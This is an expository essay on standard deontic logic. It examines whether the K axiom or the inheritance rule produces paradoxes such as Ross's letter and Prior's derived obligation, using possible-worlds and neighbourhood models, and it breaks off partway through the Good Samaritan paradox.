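# The K axiom and the paradoxes of deontic logic

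## What standard deontic logic says

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. Its name comes from the Greek *déon*, "what is binding". Fourteenth-century philosophers related obligation to necessity and permission to possibility, and Leibniz spoke of "modalities of law", as Hilpinen and McNamara recount in *Deontic Logic* (2012). The modern subject begins with Georg Henrik von Wright's paper *Deontic Logic* (1957), first published in 1951. By the 1960s logicians had turned his proposal into a benchmark, standard deontic logic (SDL), which treats "it is obligatory that" much as modal logic treats "it is necessary that".

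Standard deontic logic (SDL) is simple, but it has faced problems for about as long as it has existed. In SDL, if you ought to post a letter, you also ought to post it or burn it. Other derivations reach a contradiction from an ordinary description of someone who has broken a duty. Philosophers call these results the deontic paradoxes. An obvious possible source is the K axiom, which lets us derive new duties from ones we already accept: if a conditional is obligatory and its antecedent is obligatory, so is its consequent. But SDL always combines K with other principles, so the paradoxes may come from K or from something else in the system.

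In *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, Sven Ove Hansson (2002) blames most of the major paradoxes on inheritance rather than K. Inheritance is the rule that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. Hansson calls this rule "necessitation", a name most logicians reserve for a different rule. Whether he is right about the paradoxes depends on exactly what K means and what the other principles add to it.

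### The language and the axioms

SDL starts from classical propositional logic, with letters p, q and so on for sentences, and the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if–then). The conditional p→q is material, so it is false only when p is true and q is false. The sign ⊤ stands for any tautology and ⊥ for any contradiction. SDL adds one operator, O. The formula Op means that p is obligatory, and Pp, short for ¬O¬p, means that p is permitted. A sentence p is forbidden when its negation is obligatory, written O¬p. O can attach to any sentence, including one that already contains O, so OOp is a formula. Op ∧ ¬p is also a formula, and it describes a violated obligation.

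A small example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) helps in reading the axioms. You ought to visit Tom (t). You also ought to hand him a letter from Jane (l) if you visit him. Besides all tautologies and modus ponens (from p and p→q, infer q), SDL has two axioms and one rule:

- K axiom: O(p→q) → (Op → Oq)
- No-conflict axiom: Op → ¬O¬p
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, so is Op

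By K, the duties Ot and O(t→l) together imply Ol, the duty to hand over the letter. It is hard to object to this inference. In O(t→l), the conditional is inside the operator, so the formula means that you ought not to visit Tom and keep the letter. To say instead that a duty to hand over the letter comes into force once you visit, you would write t→Ol. The English sentence "if you visit Tom, you ought to give him the letter" can mean either, and much of the later trouble about broken duties comes from this ambiguity.

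K also has an equivalent in terms of permission, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* gives as ¬P(p∧¬q) → (P¬q → P¬p). Suppose you are not permitted to visit Tom without handing over the letter. Then if you may leave the letter undelivered, you may also skip the visit.

Under the no-conflict axiom, if you ought to visit Tom, it is not the case that you ought not to visit him. Given the definition of P, the axiom is equivalent to Op→Pp, which means that whatever is obligatory is permitted. Von Wright argued for the principle from ordinary language, where he thought we would refuse to call the same act both obligatory and forbidden.

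Necessitation is a strange rule because it makes every theorem obligatory. "You visit Tom or you do not" is a theorem, so in SDL it is obligatory that you visit Tom or do not. The rule covers only theorems, so the fact that it is raining does not make rain obligatory. Its weakest form is the single formula O⊤. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes necessitation as a convenience that keeps SDL among the well-studied "normal" modal logics (those with both K and necessitation), and adds that few have defended it on its merits.

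In the logic of necessity, whatever is necessary is true. SDL leaves out the counterpart for duty, Op→p, which would mean that people always do what they ought. McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction* describes SDL as the result of replacing that principle in the normal modal logic T with the weaker Op→Pp. Logicians call this system KD, after its two axioms.

The choice of axioms for standard deontic logic is partly a matter of taste, so removing K from the list would not show which paradoxes depend on it. K and necessitation together give inheritance, because if p→q is provable, necessitation gives O(p→q) and K then gives Op→Oq. But Hansson presents the same logic with three other axioms, namely the no-conflict axiom, O⊤, and the equivalence of O(p∧q) with Op ∧ Oq, plus the rule that if two sentences are logically equivalent, one is obligatory if and only if the other is. K is a theorem of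 that system. The question about K therefore has to be about what each derivation needs, whichever axioms are used.

Experts disagree about SDL, despite the word "standard" in its name. Hilpinen and McNamara think the label is a misnomer, and they judge that most researchers reject at least one theorem of SDL on some prominent reading of O. Others would add a principle that SDL does not prove, O(Op→p), which says that it ought to be the case that whatever ought to be so is so.

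### Acceptable worlds

The usual semantics for SDL uses possible worlds, complete ways things might be. A model has a set of worlds, a record of which sentences are true at each, and a relation that fixes, for every world w, which worlds are acceptable from the standpoint of w. Two conditions do the rest:

- Op is true at w when p is true at every world acceptable from w.
- For every w, at least one world is acceptable from w.

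So Pp is true at w when p holds at some acceptable world. A formula is valid if it is true at every world of every such model, and the valid formulas are exactly the theorems of SDL.

One model has two worlds, *a* and *b*. In *a* you stay at home, so t and l are both false. In *b* you visit Tom and hand over the letter, so both are true. Only *b* is acceptable from either world. Ot is therefore true at *a* although t is false there, which means that you ought to visit Tom but do not. O(t→l) and Ol are also true at *a*, because t→l and l are both true at *b*.

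K holds at *a* whatever sentences p and q stand for. If O(p→q) and Op are true at *a*, then p→q and p are both true at *b*, the only world acceptable from *a*. Modus ponens holds inside every world, so q is also true at *b*, and Oq is therefore true at *a*. Necessitation holds too, because a theorem is true at every world, including *b*, and is therefore obligatory at *a*. If there were more acceptable worlds, the same arguments would apply to each of them.

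Unlike K and necessitation, the no-conflict axiom requires that some world *b* be acceptable from *a*. If Op is true at *a*, then p is true at *b*, so ¬p is false at *b* and O¬p is false at *a*. Suppose we break the second condition and let no world be acceptable from *a*. Then every sentence is obligatory at *a*, including t, ¬t and even ⊥, because there is no acceptable world where it is false. The no-conflict axiom fails, while K and necessitation still hold.

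One can drop the no-conflict axiom by changing which worlds are acceptable. K and necessitation, however, follow from the word "every" in the condition for Op, so they hold whatever the acceptability relation is. Anyone who wants to reject either has to change the truth condition for Op or what counts as a world.

In one variant, worlds are ranked from better to worse, and the acceptable worlds are the best ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logic is still SDL if the ranking compares every pair of worlds, is transitive and always has a top. The ranking doesn't change the logic here, but it is useful for duties that hold only under a condition, because one can then consider the best worlds among those that meet the condition.

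Both versions resemble a much older idea. Leibniz defined the obligatory as what is necessary for a good person to do, and in the 1950s Stig Kanger took Op to mean that p follows from what morality prescribes. Hilpinen and McNamara show that definitions of this sort yield all of SDL, provided the prescriptions can be met. These definitions also make it easier to see why someone might be uneasy. You may have been given two duties, one about Tom and one about the letter, but the model contains only the worlds in which all goes as it should. Whatever is true in all those worlds counts as obligatory, whether or not anyone would have thought to demand it.

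### Von Wright's system of 1951

Von Wright's system, which started the field, differs slightly from SDL. It applies O and P to kinds of act, such as theft or smoking, whereas SDL applies them to sentences. Von Wright took permission as basic and defined an act as forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if its negation is forbidden. Because O applies only to kinds of act, OOA makes no sense, since "smoking is obligatory" does not name an act. Mixed formulas such as A→OA and the formula for a broken duty are ruled out for the same reason.

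Two principles govern permission. The first is that a disjunction of acts is permitted if and only if at least one of the acts is. For example, speaking loudly or smoking is permitted in a reading-room if and only if speaking loudly is permitted there or smoking is. The second is that for any act, either the act or its negation is permitted, which amounts to the no-conflict axiom. Von Wright used the first principle and ordinary propositional logic to prove, by truth table, that if A is obligatory and doing A commits us to doing B, then B is obligatory. This is K in different notation. He called it "intuitively obvious" that this principle is a truth of logic.

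Von Wright did not think the same of O⊤, the claim that a tautologous act, one that an agent performs whatever he does, is obligatory. He found that neither ordinary language nor logical argument settled the question, and he laid down a Principle of Deontic Contingency, by which logic alone does not make a tautologous act obligatory or a contradictory act forbidden. He compared duty to knowledge. A proposition can be a tautology without anyone knowing it, and perhaps duty is more like knowledge than necessity in this respect.

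There is a decent case for von Wright's caution. "Nothing is obligatory" could seemingly be true, and presumably was true before there were any agents, but in SDL it is logically false. The usual reply, which Hilpinen and McNamara report from earlier work by Dagfinn Føllesdal and Hilpinen, is that O⊤ excludes only empty systems of norms, and that a duty nobody can fail to fulfil is not much of a worry. In von Wright's system, O⊤ would indeed exclude only empty systems, because if any act is obligatory, the tautologous act is obligatory too.

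His position can be expressed in the language of SDL by changing the truth condition for O. In a system that Hilpinen and McNamara call VW, Op is true at a world when at least one world is acceptable from it and p holds at every such world. In the earlier model where nothing is acceptable from *a*, everything was obligatory at *a* under SDL's condition, but nothing is under this one, not even ⊤. K is still valid, and so is the no-conflict axiom, even without the requirement that some world be acceptable.

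This early system matters to the question about K because it has K and inheritance but not O⊤, and it still has the paradoxes. Sixteen years later, in *Deontic Logics*, von Wright (1967) restated it as a set of axioms and went through several of the best-known puzzles, beginning with the posted letter, and all of them arise in the system. Giving up O⊤ may be right on other grounds, but it will not remove those puzzles.

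### What counts as a paradox, and as a cure

Deontic logicians use the word "paradox" loosely, and Hilpinen and McNamara remark that "puzzle" or "challenge" often seems less loaded. The word covers at least three complaints, which do not all need the same remedy.

Von Wright introduces the paradoxes of deontic logic as counterintuitive formulas that can be proved in standard deontic logic (SDL). One example is Op→O(p∨q), which implies that if you ought to post a letter, you ought to post it or burn it. No contradiction follows from this formula, and a defender of SDL can still say that it is true and merely odd to say aloud.

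That defence does not help when plainly compatible premises are inconsistent in SDL. You might promise Jones that you will meet him and promise Smith that you won't, as people sometimes do. If these promises give you a duty to meet Jones (Oj) and a duty not to (O¬j), the no-conflict axiom makes your situation logically impossible. A defender of SDL must then either say that at least one of the duties is not real or argue that the formulas mistranslate them.

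The remaining complaint is loss of independence, where sentences that seem to make separate points follow from one another when written in symbols. Suppose that you ought to visit Tom (t), and that if you do not visit him you ought to phone (c). If we write the instruction about phoning as O(¬t→c), it already follows from Ot, because you visit Tom in every acceptable world and so there is no acceptable world in which you neither visit nor phone. The opposite instruction, O(¬t→¬c), follows for the same reason. If we instead write the instruction as ¬t→Oc, it follows from t, so it is true of anyone who visits Tom, whatever their duties about phoning. McNamara and Prakken list consistency and independence as separate requirements on Roderick Chisholm's set of sentences about a man who ought to help his neighbours, and each of the obvious ways of writing those sentences in SDL fails one of the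 two.

The last case shows why these complaints should be kept separate. The step from t to ¬t→Oc uses only propositional logic, so no weakening of K, necessitation or inheritance could block it. If that step is the paradox, the fault lies in using the material conditional to express a conditional duty.

Any replacement for SDL should therefore block the bad conclusion while keeping the duties we want to infer. Blocking the conclusion is easy on its own, since a logic with no principles for O has no odd theorems about duty, but it has no useful ones either. In *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'*, Lou Goble (2009) judged several logics designed to allow conflicting duties against three criteria of adequacy, and found all the existing proposals he examined unsatisfactory.

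The visit to Tom shows how easily a repair can fail the second test. The original version of the example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds the two promises about Jones to the duties Ot and O(t→l), and supposes that the visit and the letter are compatible with keeping either promise. The whole set is inconsistent in SDL. Logicians have tried to restore consistency by giving up aggregation (the step from Op and Oq to O(p∧q)), by dropping or weakening inheritance, and by weakening classical logic. Each of these changes also invalidates the inference to Ol, so you can no longer conclude that you ought to give Tom his letter, even though neither promise concerns the letter.

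## How K, necessitation, inheritance and aggregation depend on one another

The step from Ot and O(t→l) to Ol is an instance of K, so it is odd that giving up aggregation or inheritance should block it. Models of acceptable worlds can't show why, because K, inheritance and aggregation hold in all of them. We need models in which some of these principles hold while others fail.

### Neighbourhood models

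A neighbourhood model has worlds but no acceptability relation. Instead, each world w has a list of the propositions that are obligatory there, where a proposition is the set of worlds at which it is true. Op is true at w when the set of worlds where p is true is on w's list. There are no constraints on the list. It can be empty, it can include the empty set (the proposition that any contradiction expresses), and it can leave out the set of all worlds (the proposition that any tautology expresses).

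Pacuit (2007), in *Neighborhood Semantics for Modal Logic*, credits these models to Dana Scott and Richard Montague, who developed them independently. Krister Segerberg presented the basic results in 1971, and Brian Chellas included them in his textbook *Modal Logic* (1980), from which later writers take most of their names and definitions. Pacuit adds that for at least fifteen years after Segerberg's essay, logicians studied the resulting logics mainly for their mathematical interest.

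Three worlds are enough for most purposes:

- World 1: you visit Tom and keep Jane's letter in your pocket.
- World 2: you visit Tom and hand over the letter.
- World 3: you stay at home.

Here t ("you visit Tom") is the set {1,2}, and l ("you hand over the letter") is {2}. The conditional t→l is false only where you visit and keep the letter, so it is {2,3}. If a world's list contains only {1,2}, your only duty at that world is to visit Tom.

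Replacement of equivalents is the only one of the principles about O that holds in every neighbourhood model. If p and q are logically equivalent, they are true at the same worlds, so they correspond to the same set of worlds, and that set is either on the list or not. The logic of all neighbourhood models, called E, consists of classical propositional logic plus replacement, and it is very weak. *Classical systems* (Sergot 2007), lecture notes based on Chellas, gives a three-world model in which p∧q is obligatory at one world although p is not, and a contradiction is obligatory at another.

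Even a looser kind of possible-worlds model would not let replacement fail, at least if the truth of Op depends on p only through the worlds where p is true. Bonnay and Westerståhl (2023), in *Carnap's Problem for Modal Logic*, show that neighbourhood semantics is the most general semantics of that compositional kind. Anyone who rejects replacement therefore has to stop treating propositions as sets of worlds.

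Every other principle amounts to a condition on the lists:

- Inheritance holds when, for any set on a list, every larger set that includes it is on the list too.
- Aggregation holds when, for any two sets on a list, their overlap is on the list.
- O⊤ holds when every list contains the set of all worlds.
- The no-conflict axiom holds when no list contains both a set and its complement.
- The no-impossible-duty axiom holds when no list contains the empty set.

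The condition for K is clumsier. If a list contains both p and the set of worlds where p is false or q is true, it must contain q. It is hard to see at a glance which lists meet this condition, which may be why people have made mistakes about K.

The acceptable-worlds models of standard deontic logic (SDL) are a special case of neighbourhood models. We can turn one into a neighbourhood model by putting on each world's list every set that includes all the worlds acceptable from that world. Conversely, suppose there are finitely many worlds and the lists satisfy the conditions for inheritance, aggregation and O⊤. Then the overlap of all the sets on a world's list is itself on the list, and we can take the worlds in that overlap to be the ones acceptable from that world.

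This can fail when there are infinitely many worlds. Suppose worlds are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each better than the one before, and p is obligatory when it is true at every world from some number onwards. Inheritance, aggregation, O⊤ and K all hold, and no contradiction is obligatory. But for every world it is obligatory that some other world be actual, so no world is acceptable. Pacuit has a similar example built from intervals of real numbers. Sergot notes that both classes of model have the same logic, so the difference does not affect what is provable. But someone can accept K, necessitation and the no-conflict axiom without believing that there is a best, or even an acceptable, way for things to be.

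### K and aggregation

K and necessitation together give inheritance. In any logic with replacement, necessitation is equivalent to O⊤, because every theorem is equivalent to ⊤ and is therefore obligatory if ⊤ is. The relation between K and aggregation is less obvious.

Take inheritance for granted, and leave necessitation out altogether. Then K yields aggregation:

1. p→(q→(p∧q)) is a tautology.
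2. Op→O(q→(p∧q)), from 1 by inheritance.
3. O(q→(p∧q))→(Oq→O(p∧q)), an instance of K.
4. (Op∧Oq)→O(p∧q), from 2 and 3.

Aggregation also yields K, by a proof that Pacuit sets out line by line:

1. ((p→q)∧p)→q is a tautology.
2. O((p→q)∧p)→Oq, from 1 by inheritance.
3. (O(p→q)∧Op)→O((p→q)∧p), an instance of aggregation.
4. O(p→q)→(Op→Oq), from 2 and 3.

So for anyone who accepts inheritance, K and aggregation stand or fall together. Neither proof uses O⊤, and neither uses the no-conflict axiom.

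The second proof derives the duty to deliver Tom's letter in two steps. Aggregation combines Ot and O(t→l) into a duty to do both, which is equivalent to O(t∧l), the duty to visit Tom and deliver the letter. Inheritance then takes us from O(t∧l) to Ol, the duty to deliver the letter. Without aggregation we cannot derive O(t∧l), and without inheritance we cannot get from it to Ol. Someone who keeps aggregation and gives up inheritance could still recover Ol by adopting K as a separate axiom instead of deriving it from those two principles.

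Pacuit illustrates this dependence with an example from outside ethics, in which Op means "p has a probability above two thirds". Whatever follows from a likely proposition is at least as likely, so inheritance holds. Aggregation fails, because two independent events with a probability of 3/4 each have only a 9/16 chance of both happening. K must then fail too. In this case p has probability 3/4 and p→(p∧q) has probability 13/16, but p∧q has only 9/16. The same pattern appears in games, where Ann may have one strategy that guarantees p and another that guarantees q, but none that guarantees both. Duties that come from separate promises look at least a little like this, since each promise gives a reason for one thing and nobody promised the combination.

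### Six small models

Without inheritance, neither K nor aggregation implies the other. Each model below uses the three worlds of the visit to Tom, and all three worlds have the same list.

| Obligatory propositions | K | Inheritance | Aggregation | O⊤ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {2} | holds | fails | holds | fails |
| {1}, {2} | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| {1,2}, {2,3}, {1,2,3} | fails | holds | fails | holds |
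| {2}, {1,2,3} | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| {2}, {1,2}, {2,3} | holds | fails | holds | fails |
| none | holds | holds | holds | fails |

The no-conflict axiom holds in all six, because no list contains a set along with its complement.

When {2} is the only obligatory proposition, your one duty is to visit Tom and hand over the letter. A counterexample to K would need p and p→q both to be obligatory, so both would have to be {2}. But if p is {2}, then p→q is true at worlds 1 and 3, where p is false, so it cannot be {2}. K therefore holds vacuously, since its two premises are never true together. Inheritance fails because visiting Tom, {1,2}, follows from visiting him and handing over the letter but is not obligatory. The same reasoning applies to any model with a single obligatory proposition that is true at some worlds and false at others.

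Suppose next that you promised Jane you would visit Tom and give him the letter, and promised her brother you would visit Tom and keep it from him. Now {1} and {2} are both obligatory. K again holds vacuously. If p is either of these, p→q is true at two or more worlds, so it is not obligatory, because the list has only one-world propositions. Aggregation fails because the intersection of {1} and {2} is the empty set, which is not on the list.

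K would fail without world 3, even though neither promise mentions staying at home. With only worlds 1 and 2, each duty would be the negation of the other. If p is {1}, then p→⊥ would be {2}, which is on the list, so K would require ⊥ to be on the list as well. K fails for this reason in the model that Pacuit uses against aggregation, which has only two worlds. More generally, since ¬p is equivalent to p→⊥, K and replacement are enough to derive O⊥ from Op and O¬p, without aggregation or inheritance.

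If the list contains {1,2}, {2,3} and the set of all worlds, then you ought to visit Tom, Ot, and you ought not to visit him without handing over the letter, O(t→l). But it is not the case that you ought to hand over the letter, because {2} is not on the list, so K fails. Inheritance holds, since the only larger set that includes {1,2} or {2,3} is the set of all worlds, which is also on the list. Chellas's minimal deontic logic, which keeps inheritance and O⊤ but gives up aggregation, allows this model.

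Aggregation does not imply K either, even together with O⊤, as a list containing only {2} and the set of all worlds shows. Let p be "you visit Tom and hand over the letter" and q be "you visit Tom". Then p→q is obligatory because it is a tautology, and p is obligatory, but q is not. Pacuit uses a list of the same form to refute K in E.

K holds only vacuously in the first two models, because its premises are never true together. In the model with {2}, {1,2} and {2,3}, they can be, since Ot, O(t→l) and Ol are all true. K never fails there because the list contains exactly the propositions that are true at world 2 and false somewhere. If p and p→q are both on the list, q is true at world 2. And q must be false somewhere, since otherwise p→q would be true everywhere and would not be on the list. So q is on the list too. Inheritance fails in this model only when the consequence is a tautology.

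Pacuit's notes mistakenly state as a lemma that adding K to E produces the same logic as adding inheritance and aggregation to E. The proof derives K from inheritance and aggregation, but the models where only {2}, or only {1} and {2}, are obligatory refute the converse.

### Names for the weaker logics

Chellas sorted modal logics by how much they let one infer under the operator. Sergot presents the scheme as a series of rules, each stronger than the last:

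- A classical logic has replacement of equivalents.
- A monotonic logic has inheritance.
- A regular logic allows the inference from "p and q together imply r" to "Op and Oq together imply Or".
- A normal logic allows the same inference from any number of premises, including none.

The rule for normal logics is necessitation when there are no premises. The regular rule is equivalent to inheritance plus aggregation, so every regular logic contains K. In a regular deontic logic, you can reason from your duties as you would from any other premises, except that you need at least one duty to start with.

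The same information can be drawn as a cube. *Hypersequent calculi for non-normal modal and deontic logics* (Dalmonte, Lellmann and colleagues, 2020) places E at the bottom corner and reaches the other seven by adding one or more of O⊤, aggregation, and O(p∧q)→(Op∧Oq), which is the axiom form of inheritance. K is provable at only two corners, the regular logic, which has inheritance and aggregation, and the normal logic at the top, which also has O⊤.

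E with K as an extra axiom is not on the cube. It is stronger than E, but the small models show that it contains none of the three principles that generate the cube. Adding O⊤ to it gives the strongest logic on the cube, because K and necessitation together yield inheritance and aggregation. The logic has probably received so little attention because someone who builds logics from the three usual principles will never come across it.

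Authors have not always used these names consistently. In a paper on logics for which neighbourhood semantics is incomplete, Gerson credits the term "classical" to Segerberg and uses K for aggregation. Readers of the older literature need to check which formula an author calls K before concluding that the author accepts or rejects the K axiom.

Aggregation also affects the known bounds on how hard it is to decide what is provable. Dalmonte and colleagues note that this problem is in coNP for the logics on the cube without aggregation, while the known bound for those with it is PSPACE, a class at least as large.

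Deontic logicians usually want some guarantee that duties are consistent, which they can get by forbidding either conflicts (Op→¬O¬p) or impossible duties (¬O⊥). These principles are equivalent in SDL, but according to Orlandelli (2019), in *Sequent Calculi and Interpolation for Non-Normal Modal and Deontic Logics*, neither implies the other in the weaker logic E. The no-conflict axiom yields ¬O⊥ if we add either inheritance or O⊤. If ⊥ were obligatory, inheritance would make everything obligatory, including both p and ¬p, while O⊤ would conflict with O⊥ directly. Conversely, ¬O⊥ yields the no-conflict axiom if we add aggregation, which turns Op and O¬p into O⊥. K also suffices, because ¬p is equivalent to p→⊥, so K derives O⊥ from O¬p and Op.

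Dalmonte and colleagues describe someone who must keep a phone switched on for an urgent call, attend a child's school play, and obey the rule that nobody in the audience may have a phone on. Any two of these duties can be met, but not all three. They point out that on the cube, neither consistency axiom can show that the three duties are incompatible without aggregation. In logics outside the cube, K is enough. The rule about phones is equivalent to "if your phone is on, you are not at the play". Since your phone ought to be on, K implies that you ought not to be at the play, which contradicts the no-conflict axiom. So K alone gives some of the results usually credited to aggregation.

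### Two ways to drop necessitation

Suppose someone finds O⊤ absurd and wants SDL without necessitation. What is left depends on the axioms from which we delete it.

If the axioms are K, the no-conflict axiom and necessitation, deleting necessitation also removes replacement of equivalents, which SDL derives from it. Nothing then guarantees that O(p∧q) and O(q∧p) have the same truth value. Nearly everyone would restore replacement as a separate rule. The result is E plus K and the no-conflict axiom, in which neither inheritance nor aggregation is provable. Even ¬O⊥ is unprovable, because a model where the empty set is the only obligatory proposition satisfies both axioms.

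The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* breaks SDL into smaller parts, "SDL à la carte". Besides propositional logic and replacement, the parts are O(p∧q)→(Op∧Oq), aggregation, ¬O⊥ and O⊤. Inheritance still holds without O⊤. When p implies q, p is equivalent to p∧q, so Op gives O(p∧q) by replacement, and the axiom about conjunctions then gives Oq. Since aggregation also remains, K is a theorem. The system without O⊤ is, in effect, von Wright's 1951 system.

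Von Wright's logic and E with K have little in common beyond K and the absence of O⊤. In von Wright's logic, a duty to post a letter still implies a duty to post it or burn it. This inference fails in E with K. In the model where only {2} is obligatory, you ought to visit Tom and hand over the letter, but it does not follow that you ought either to do that or to stay at home. The effect of dropping necessitation therefore depends on whether inheritance was an axiom or a consequence of other principles.

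The ambiguity affects how one should judge K. One critic may hold that K is harmless and that necessitation is responsible for the odd duties, since deleting necessitation from the usual axioms blocks the derivation of inheritance. Another, starting from the à la carte axioms, can delete O⊤, find the same duties still provable, and conclude that necessitation is harmless too. Both have done the logic correctly. In the usual axiomatization, K and necessitation each look harmless, and inheritance follows only from the two together, so one could block it by giving up either.

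### Are tautologies obligatory?

Whether to accept O⊤ depends partly on what O means. A familiar objection is that a universe without agents would contain no duties. But by the definition of permission, ¬O⊤ is equivalent to P⊥, so rejecting O⊤ means that a contradiction is permitted in such a universe. Von Wright found both O⊤ and P⊥ strange. According to Paul McNamara's essay *Deontic Logic*, by 1963 von Wright was arguing that neither expresses a real prescription.

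Defenders of O⊤ can choose a reading of O that makes it trivial. If Op means that it ought to be the case that p, then O⊤ means roughly that contradictions ought to be false, which seems harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that O then no longer has an obvious connection to what people ought to do. Kanger's idea that Op means "p follows from what morality prescribes" also makes O⊤ trivial. A tautology follows from any set of prescriptions, even an empty one, so O⊤ is true even in the universe without agents. On that reading, "nothing is obligatory" was a bad way of saying that no prescriptions are in force. This seems a fair defence of O⊤, but it changes what counts as a duty, and anyone who adopts it should expect other surprising "duties" for the same reason.

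Hansson gives an example that does not depend on empty universes. If you are morally required to pay your debts, it should not follow that you are morally required to either commit mass murder or not commit it. He is objecting to the formula Op→O⊤, which is weaker than O⊤ and is true when nothing is obligatory. Von Wright's caution does not block this formula, because under inheritance O⊤ can fail only when there are no duties.

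Dalmonte and colleagues describe a semantics for regular logics that goes back to Saul Kripke. Most worlds work as they do in the models of acceptable worlds, but a model may also contain "non-normal" worlds, where every formula of the form Op is false. K holds at these worlds because a conditional with a false antecedent is true. A universe without agents could be such a world. At every other world, O⊤ is true, along with everything else that follows from K and necessitation. Dropping O⊤ while keeping inheritance therefore has few drawbacks and few benefits.

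O⊤ matters much more to someone who wants K without inheritance. If p implies q, then p→q is a theorem, so by replacement O⊤ is equivalent to O(p→q), and K gives O⊤→(Op→Oq). So in E with K, inheritance holds in every situation where O⊤ is true. Someone who keeps K but thinks that in some situation p is obligatory and its consequence q is not must deny O⊤ in that situation, even though there are duties in it. They must agree with Hansson about the mass murder. The usual defence of O⊤, that it is a duty nobody can break, is correct, but it addresses only whether O⊤ burdens agents, which is less important than what K lets us derive from O⊤.

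We can also avoid obligatory tautologies without weakening the axioms for O. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests separating vacuous duties from those that someone could fail to fulfil, using an operator □ for "it is settled that", which logicians such as Nuel Belnap and John Horty have used in theories of agency. Something is settled when it is true however things may still turn out. O stays as it is in SDL, and p is a real duty when Op is true and p is not settled. Tautologies are always settled, so none of them is a real duty, and "there are no real duties" is consistent.

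K also holds for real duties. Suppose p→q and p are both real duties. Then Oq is true by the ordinary K axiom, and q is not settled, because if it were, p→q would be settled too. So q is a real duty. Aggregation holds for a similar reason, since a conjunction is settled only if both its parts are. Necessitation fails, and inheritance fails when the consequence is settled. The model with {2}, {1,2} and {2,3} has the same pattern, since every consequence of your duty was obligatory there except the tautology.

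The repair answers both the complaint about empty universes and the example of the debts. But it leaves inheritance mostly intact, because most of the consequences people object to are not settled. If you ought to post a letter, you still have a real duty to post it or burn it, as long as you could also leave it on the table.

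## Paradoxes that need inheritance but not K

The puzzle about posting a letter or burning it is older than modern deontic logic. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross introduced it in 1941 to attack the idea that one command can follow logically from another. Commands are neither true nor false, so a logic of commands needs an indirect method. Walter Dubislav and Jørgen Jørgensen had proposed one, as Hansen recounts in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic*. You describe the situation in which someone obeys the command, derive another statement from that description in the usual way, and turn that statement back into a command. From "Post the letter!" you get "Post the letter or burn it!", so someone who burns the letter obeys a command that follows from the original.

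Von Wright's logic turned this into a puzzle about duties. Let p be "you post the letter" and q "you burn it":

1. p→(p∨q) is a tautology.
2. Op→O(p∨q), from 1 by inheritance.

The derivation uses no instance of K, although standard deontic logic (SDL) usually derives inheritance from K and necessitation. In Chellas's minimal deontic logic, where inheritance holds and K fails, line 2 is still a theorem. K without inheritance does not yield line 2, which fails in the model where your only duty is to visit Tom and hand over the letter.

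Logicians disagree about how bad Ross's result is. Von Wright first called it odd and later "not in the least paradoxical". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an offender burns the letter and claims to have done at least one thing right. Hansen has a more general worry about the original puzzle. Since q can be anything, given a single command, any behaviour, however bad, satisfies infinitely many derived commands, and commands so easy to satisfy can hardly direct anyone.

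But SDL does not permit you to burn the letter. If you leave it unburnt in every acceptable world, O¬q is true alongside O(p∨q). The oddness also arises when the second option isn't wrong. Hansson has a duty to feed his older child and a duty to feed his younger one, and he finds it strange to say that he also has a duty to feed one or the other.

The paradox gets worse with a further principle, which Persson (2008), in *Alf Ross' paradox*, takes from the Swedish philosopher Sven Danielsson: if you ought to do a or b, and you do not do a, you ought to do b. Suppose you ought to post the letter but leave it on the table. By inheritance, you ought to post it or burn it, and by Danielsson's principle, you then ought to burn it. SDL doesn't contain this principle, since what you actually do doesn't affect which worlds are acceptable. Still, people reason this way when a host asks for wine or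 flowers and the shop has run out of wine.

Persson (2009), in *Svar till Danielsson om Alf Ross’ paradox*, replies that the inference is legitimate only if the disjunctive duty has a stronger meaning, namely that you ought to do one of the two things in preference to everything else, but neither in preference to the other. This is true of the wine and the flowers, but not of the letter, which you ought to post rather than burn. So the argument for burning the letter is invalid on either reading of "post it or burn it", because the inheritance step requires the weak reading and Danielsson's principle requires the strong one.

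### Prior's derived obligation

In 1951 von Wright had used O(p→q) to express that doing one thing commits you to doing another. Arthur Prior objected in 1954 that too many commitments then follow. Let p be "you steal" and q "you commit adultery":

1. ¬p→(p→q) is a tautology.
2. O¬p→O(p→q), from 1 by inheritance.

Since you ought not to steal, stealing commits you to adultery, and to anything else. Hansen quotes Prior calling this a "might-as-well-be-hanged-for-a-sheep-as-a-lamb morality". In ordinary life, a wrong act can commit you to something specific, such as returning what you took. A thief who doesn't return what he took does a second wrong, but he doesn't do one by staying faithful to his wife.

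Because p→q is equivalent to ¬p∨q, Prior's formula is an instance of Ross's. Von Wright eventually said so himself, but he first reacted more strongly. In 1956 he called the paradox a "real difficulty", stopped using O(p→q) to express conditional duties, and introduced a two-place operator for what is obligatory and under what condition. Both reactions make sense, because Prior's formula is no worse than Ross's as a theorem about O but is plainly false as a statement about commitment. O(p→q) is therefore a bad translation of "p commits you to q".

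The other obvious translation, p→Oq, follows from ¬p by propositional logic alone, as the instruction about phoning Tom did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Derived Obligation/Commitment (Prior 1954)* gives the example that if you are not now standing on your head, then standing on your head commits you to giving away all your money. Giving up inheritance therefore blocks Prior's derivation but does not provide a usable notion of commitment.

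### The Good Samaritan

Prior's paradox of 1958 has no disjunctions or conditionals in it. Someone has robbed Smith, and Jones ought to help him. Let h be "Jones helps Smith" and r "someone has robbed Smith". If the duty is that Jones help Smith, the robbery victim, we might write it as O(h∧r):

1. (h∧r)→r is a tautology.
2. O(h∧r)→Or, from 1 by inheritance.

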